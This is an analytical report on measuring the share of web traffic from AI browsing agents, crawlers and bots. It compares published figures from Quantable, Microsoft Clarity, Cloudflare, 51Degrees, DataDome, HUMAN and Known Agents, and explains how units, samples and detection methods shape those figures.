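A filter can flag more visits than agents made, so the flagged count can't serve as a lower bound. In the million-visit example, the filter flagged 11,780 visits, but agents had made only 2,000. The correction formula can give a lower bound even if the shop knows nothing about sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, and a lower value would raise the estimate, so p is at least (q − f) / (1 − f), with f set to its highest plausible value. If f is at most 1%, agents made at least 0.18% of the visits. If f might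 be 1.1%, the bound falls to 0.08%, and at about 1.18% it reaches zero. An upper bound would require a minimum value for sensitivity, which nobody can measure for agents they don't know about.

The boot shop had 75 verified agent sessions in October, and its filter flagged 200 of the other 9,925 sessions. If the filter's false-positive rate is at most 1%, about 99 of those flags could be false. The remaining flags would add about 100 agent sessions, for a minimum of roughly 175 before allowing for chance. If the shop can rule out only rates above 2.7%, as in FP-Agent's test, the filter could be expected to raise as many as 268 false flags. That is more than the 200 it raised, so the minimum would remain 75.

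## What published traffic figures measure

Figures for AI traffic across many websites vary even more than estimates for a single shop. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, reports that browsing agents made up 0.2% of visitors in a sample from November. The data company 51Degrees found that AI bots accounted for 13% of web sessions, and Cloudflare puts bots at about 60% of requests for web pages. All three figures can be right because they cover different kinds of visitors and use different units.

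### Where the figures come from

Packer's data comes from Telltale Bot, a detection service that the analytics firm Quantable had been running for about two months. Benjamin (2026) reports the 51Degrees figure in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*. Cloudflare publishes its own figure on its statistics page, Cloudflare Radar. PPC Land puts Cloudflare's figure at 57.4% for one week in June 2026, and Packer puts it at over 60%.

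Microsoft Clarity has published two studies of browsing agents. Rijo (2026) describes the first in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, and the second is *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026). *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a report by DataDome, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises one by the security company HUMAN. Known Agents publishes a running tally from its customers, *The Agentic Web Index*.

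| Source | Period | Sample | Figure and unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantable, in Packer | 30 days to 28 November 2026 | 9.8 million visitors | Browsing agents 0.2% of visitors, bots 44% |
| Clarity's first study, in Rijo | 13 August–9 September 2026 | 230,511 projects (usually one website each) | 5.2 million agent sessions |
| Microsoft Clarity, second study | 18–30 November 2026 | 979 shopping sites with the most agent traffic | 5.1 million agent sessions |
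| Cloudflare Radar, in PPC Land | Week to 5 June 2026 | Sites using Cloudflare | Bots 57.4% of requests for HTML, the format of web pages |
| 51Degrees, in Benjamin | Year to May 2026 | Over 3 billion visits | AI bots 13% of sessions |
| DataDome, in Pogorelec | July–September 2026 | DataDome's customers | Nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests |
| HUMAN, in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* | 2025 | About 1,200 customers | AI-driven traffic nearly tripled |
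| Known Agents | Continuously updated | Over 5,000 websites | Bots 35% of visits, 28% of those AI-related |

The companies also disagree about what counts as AI.

| Company | What it counts | How it detects it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantable | AI assistants that operate a browser | Its own detector, on visitors that run JavaScript | The detector |
| Microsoft | Browsing agents from three companies, later five | Not described in the first study | Free analytics with an agent dashboard |
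| Cloudflare | Bots of every kind | Its own bot detection | Bot controls |
| 51Degrees | AI companies' bots, without Google's search crawler | Named bots | Device-detection data |
| DataDome | AI crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents | Its own classification | Bot protection |
| HUMAN | Training crawlers, scrapers and browsing agents | Its own classification | Bot and ad-fraud protection |
| Known Agents | AI crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents | A directory of known agents | Agent analytics and blocking |

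Every company in the table has a product that people may value more if they think automated traffic matters. Packer concedes that 0.2% is an odd headline for a firm that sells agent detection, which makes the figure a little more credible. But Telltale Bot also detects ordinary bots, and it found many of them.

### One website with all three percentages

The invented figures below describe a month at one website, where each visitor makes one session.

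| Visitor | Runs JavaScript | Sessions | Pages requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | 5,580 | 22,000 |
| Browsing agents | Yes | 20 | 140 |
| Other bots in real browsers | Yes | 4,400 | 9,000 |
| AI crawlers and fetchers | No | 1,950 | 10,000 |
| Other crawlers | No | 3,050 | 14,000 |

An analytics tag records the 10,000 visitors that run JavaScript. Of these, 20 (0.2%) are browsing agents and 4,400 (44%) are other bots. AI crawlers and fetchers made 1,950 (13%) of the 15,000 sessions in the server log. Automated visitors of all kinds requested 33,140 (60%) of the 55,140 pages.

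Only the 0.2% figure measures agents that operate a browser for a user. The 13% from 51Degrees is mostly crawlers. Amazon's bot accounted for 4.1% of all sessions, Meta's for 2.9% and Bing's for 1.35%. 51Degrees left out Google's search crawler because nobody outside Google can tell which of its visits serve AI.

Known Agents' figures fit this pattern. If bots make 35% of visits and 28% of bot visits are AI-related, AI bots make about 10% of all visits, not far from 13%. Browsing agents don't appear in its list of the most active types, where the smallest entry has 0.2% of bot visits, so they made at most about 0.07% of all visits that Known Agents recorded.

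The traffic that DataDome labels "AI agent" also comes mostly from crawlers. Two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of the requests in the third quarter. Browsing agents made 58.2 million requests in September, which is about 0.7% of the month's total if September had a third of the quarter's traffic.

### Packer's comparison with Cloudflare

Telltale Bot found 44% bots, while Cloudflare reported over 60%. Telltale Bot covers only visitors that run JavaScript, whereas Cloudflare's figure includes page requests from the simplest crawlers. To see whether this explained the gap, Packer looked up Cloudflare's figure for JSON, a data format that scripts often request after a page has loaded, and found that bots made 39% of those requests. Packer concludes that bots make up about 60% of all traffic to web pages, but about 40% of traffic from software that can run JavaScript.

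The explanation is convincing, although the close match between 44% and 39% is partly luck, because Packer counts visitors and Cloudflare counts requests. A person who browses for ten minutes may trigger hundreds of JSON requests, while a bot that leaves after one page triggers only a few, so bots' share of requests could be much lower than their share of visitors. But as Packer points out, simple bots can also request JSON directly, which would raise their share of requests.

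The comparison does not test whether the 0.2% figure is accurate. If Telltale Bot wrongly flagged one visitor in 500, it would report 0.2% even on a web with no agents. The true share would be higher than reported if it missed agents in people's own browsers.

### What share Clarity's counts imply

Clarity's first study counted agent sessions but didn't report their share of all sessions. Packer divided the 5.2 million agent sessions by 230,511 projects and got about 23 per project in four weeks, or less than one a day. Agents would account for about 0.05% of sessions if the average project had 50,000 a month, or about 0.25% if it had 10,000. Packer thinks most reasonable guesses put Clarity's share below Telltale Bot's. Packer expected a lower share because Clarity's data ended in early September and covered only agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

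Four days after Packer's article, Microsoft published counts of human and agent sessions for its 979 shopping sites. On the busiest day, Saturday 28 November, there were 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human ones, so agents accounted for about 0.09% of the total. Packer's comparable figure, which excludes ordinary bots, is 0.35% of visitors. The two studies used different detectors and units, but in both, browsing agents were well below 1%.

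Microsoft probably ranked the sites with the most agent traffic by their number of agent sessions, which favours very large shops. That would explain why agents made up such a low share of their traffic. These sites averaged more than 550,000 human sessions each that Saturday. A small shop with 50 agents among 1,000 visitors would have had a share of 5% but too few agent sessions to make the list.

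### Whose websites are in the sample

Companies that measure traffic usually measure their own customers' traffic. Packer acknowledges that people rarely sign up for Telltale Bot or put a site behind Cloudflare unless they suspect a bot problem, so both companies' bot shares are probably too high for the web as a whole. Cloudflare's sample is much larger, about a fifth of web traffic by Packer's estimate, but its size doesn't remove this bias.

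DataDome's customers pay specifically for bot protection, and in early 2026 the company described its network as more than 400 enterprises. In another release, it reported that agents generated 9.75% of one customer's traffic over 30 days. One customer isn't enough to establish what is typical, and "agent" in that release may again include crawlers.

A few large sites can also dominate a total. In December 2025, Akamai found that AI bot traffic had grown by 185 million requests a day across all its customers and by 203 million among the 20 customers with the most such traffic. Traffic to everyone else must have fallen by 18 million requests a day. Akamai gives growth factors of 1.42 for all customers and 1.25 for the top 20, but these would mean the top 20 started with more traffic than all customers combined. Swapping the two factors resolves the contradiction.

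Samples differ especially clearly in their figures for individual companies. 51Degrees attributes 0.09% of sessions to OpenAI's bots. At Known Agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User alone makes 3.3% of bot visits, or about 1.2% of all visits, which is about 13 times the 51Degrees share for all of OpenAI's bots. Part of the gap may come from how each company defines a session or a visit. Known Agents' index also includes a bot named Known Agent, apparently the company's own monitoring bot, which makes 5.5% of bot visits, more than ChatGPT-User.

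Even estimates of bots' total share of web traffic vary widely. The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) cites the CDN company Fastly, while Benjamin cites another Fastly estimate of 49%. Imperva, a security company, put automated traffic at 51% in 2024 and over 53% in 2025. *terms.txt* explains that Imperva counts all requests, including those between programs that never load a web page. Imperva's figures can't be compared directly with Cloudflare's, and they don't isolate AI agents.

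### Growth from a small base

HUMAN reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 80 times the previous year's traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that these agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. Because total AI-driven traffic nearly tripled, they accounted for only about 2.5% of its growth, assuming that all these figures compare full years. Scraper traffic grew by a smaller percentage, 597%, but added far more traffic.

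Azad and Waters (2026), who themselves work at HUMAN, warn against headlines of this kind in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*. They argue that a single total for AI activity hides differences between advertisers, channels and kinds of automation. They describe agents as a risk to watch but not yet a main source of abuse.

Clarity's first study reported that agent sessions rose 88% in three weeks. Rijo objected that the study gave no starting volume. Writing for Microsoft in *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse*, Naghdy (2026) reported that weekly sessions had reached almost 2 million, so the starting volume was about 1 million. If those sessions came from all 230,511 projects, the average project went from between four and five agent sessions a week to between eight and nine.

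At that rate, a share of 0.2% would pass 5% in just over 15 weeks. Packer compares such forecasts to predicting a toddler's height from a newborn's first two months. The November figures are also weak evidence for a continued surge. OpenAI's sessions on the 979 shopping sites fell earlier in the holiday period and recovered on Cyber Monday. Between Thanksgiving and the Saturday peak, agent sessions rose 25% and human sessions 19%, so the agents' share hardly changed.

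DataDome's count of requests from browsing agents rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September. A third of September's total came from Muse, Meta's personal agent, which became fully available only on 22 September. Without Muse, the count still tripled, to 38.7 million. Comet's traffic, however, fell 65% from July to September.

Promotions can also affect traffic figures. Over the Black Friday weekend, Meta paid Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase. Muse's daily sessions on the shopping sites were 53% higher from Black Friday to Cyber Monday than in the previous nine days. The Black Friday sales would have caused some of that increase without the payments, and Microsoft's data don't show how much each contributed.

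### Growth from wider or better detection

A count of agents can rise because the detector recognises more of them, as the bot count did when Wikimedia revised its filter. Clarity's second study added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies in the first. Muse accounted for 59% of the 5.1 million agent sessions in the second study. Without the two added companies, the total would have been about 2 million.

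Comparing the two studies would therefore mix wider coverage with real growth. Much of the added traffic was probably new, though, since Muse was not fully available until after the first study ended. A fair comparison would use the same agents and websites in both periods.

Adding checks can also raise the count of invalid traffic. Azad and Waters report that LinkedIn detected invalid traffic better after adding HUMAN's behavioural analysis and click checks to its own checks. An advertiser who saw only the rising count of invalid clicks might mistake better detection for more fraud.

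DoubleVerify's *AI Crawlers and Scrapers Are Contributing to an 86% Increase* (2025) reports that the rate of general invalid traffic (GIVT) in advertising rose 86% in the second half of 2024 from a year earlier. Monthly volumes passed 2 billion ad requests for the first time in the fourth quarter. DoubleVerify linked the rise to AI crawlers and scrapers, which produced 16% of impressions from known bots in 2024.

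That 16% is too small to explain most of the increase. For every 100 units of GIVT in late 2023, there were 186 in late 2024. If AI scrapers generated 16% of all 186, they contributed about 30 units, or roughly a third of the rise, even if there were none the year before. Scrapers that DoubleVerify didn't class as AI may have contributed more. GIVT also spiked around the US election and the shopping holidays.

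### How a figure changes in repetition

In June 2024, AI bots accessed about 39% of the million most popular sites using Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's *Declare your AIndependence*. Wang and colleagues give the figure as 38.7%. They correctly describe it as a share of websites in their introduction, but mistakenly describe it as a share of web traffic in their background section.

Reaching 39% of websites is very different from making 39% of requests. Suppose 100 websites receive 1,000 requests each, and an AI crawler makes one request to each of 39 sites. AI bots have then reached 39% of the sites but made only 0.039% of the requests. The paper's other figures also make a 39% share of traffic implausible. It puts bots of all kinds at 51% of web traffic in 2024, so AI bots would have made about three-quarters of bot traffic. It then puts AI bots at 8.7% of HTML traffic in 2025, so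 their share would have fallen sharply during a period of rapid growth.

Descriptions of Cloudflare's June 2026 figure have changed in a similar way, partly through Cloudflare's own statements. Radar counts requests for HTML from bots of every kind. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* calls the figure a share of HTTP requests, which would include requests for every image and script, and quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, crediting the growth of "agentic traffic". Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* goes further, describing the milestone as agent traffic crossing a threshold and saying that over half of "traffic on the Internet" is non-human.

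Bots can account for a much larger share of HTML requests than of all requests or of the data sent, because HTML counts leave out the images and scripts that people's browsers request and simple crawlers often skip. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that guests on the company's podcast also doubted that the figure meant what people thought.

Most of these bots were not agents either. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare data showing that AI crawlers generated 20.3% of verified bot traffic in May. That percentage leaves out bots that Cloudflare hasn't verified, so it can't be multiplied by 57% to get AI's share of web traffic. Security Boulevard (2025) reports that AI grew from 2.6% to over 10% of verified bot traffic on DataDome's network in eight months of 2025, but part of that rise could be due to other verified bots making fewer requests.

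The share of crawling that serves AI training depends on which crawlers are counted. *terms.txt* cites a Cloudflare figure of 79% for July 2025, while Cloudflare's 2026 post gives 22% for spring 2025 and 52% for June 2026. The 79% covers only crawlers that Cloudflare classes as AI-specific, whereas the later series probably includes mixed-purpose crawlers, such as Google's. Combining the two series would suggest that training's share fell from 79% to 52%, although Cloudflare's later series shows a steep rise.

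Published growth figures can describe a share of traffic rather than its volume. Benjamin reports a 62.5% increase in AI companies' bot traffic, but that is exactly the relative increase from 8% to 13% of sessions, so it measures growth in the bots' share. If total sessions also grew, the bots' traffic grew by more than 62.5%.

According to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026), the quarter's 17.7 billion requests were more than double the pace in its previous report. If that was the report on January and February, the comparison is between three months and two. The monthly average rose by roughly half, from about 4 billion to 5.9 billion.

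Figures for "AI traffic" can also count people who follow links from a chatbot. PPC Land's account of an earlier Clarity study, published in December 2025, says that such visits from ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools grew 155% in eight months. Known Agents puts these referrals at 0.1% of human visits.

### What agents did on the websites

Clarity's first study recorded a checkout event in 25.21% of agent sessions, compared with 14.65% of human sessions on the same sites. Packer adds that about 20% of agent sessions submitted a form. One would expect these rates from visitors that arrive with a task, and they distinguish agents sharply from crawlers.

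The checkout figure does not show that agents bought anything. Microsoft can't separate the agent's part of a session from the person's, and people often take over to log in or pay. Clarity also infers many of these events from button text and interaction patterns, so some are false positives. Site owners can hide or customise the events, so the same action can count on one site and not on another.

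Rijo calculated that the percentages seem to be based on about 1.2 million sessions instead of the full 5.2 million. If Clarity used only sessions with at least one recorded event, about 300,000 agent sessions included a checkout event, which is 25% of the smaller number but 6% of the full total. The human percentage may have a similar problem, so the comparison between the two could still hold.

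The November study counted purchases directly:

| Company | Purchase rate | Agent sessions | Sessions with any action | Sessions with a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.20% | 3.04 million | 51% | 6,148 |
| OpenAI | 0.17% | 1.92 million | 47% | 3,306 |
| Google | 0.09% | 74,000 | 45% | 63 |
| Anthropic | 0.71% | 54,000 | 39% | 379 |
| Microsoft | 0.90% | 40,000 | 61% | 355 |

An "action" here is something like adding a product to the basket or starting the checkout. Microsoft concludes that people mainly use agents to browse and do research. The low purchase rates support this, but they may not include some sales that agents helped to make. If an agent compares boots and its user later buys a pair on a phone, Clarity would presumably record the purchase only in the user's own session.

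The two studies cover different websites, months and agents, and the checkout percentage may have a smaller base, so their results do not mean that agents reach the checkout in a quarter of sessions and then almost always fail. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Microsoft's Copilot had the highest purchase rate, but its users may have given it different tasks, and purchases in its sessions may have involved more human help.

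DataDome measured where Muse went by counting requests instead of sessions. In its sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments, baskets and forms, and 81% of those went to forms. Forms therefore received about 7% of Muse's sampled requests. This figure can't be compared with the 20% of sessions in Clarity's data that included a form submission, because a session can contain dozens of requests and reaching a form is not the same as submitting it.
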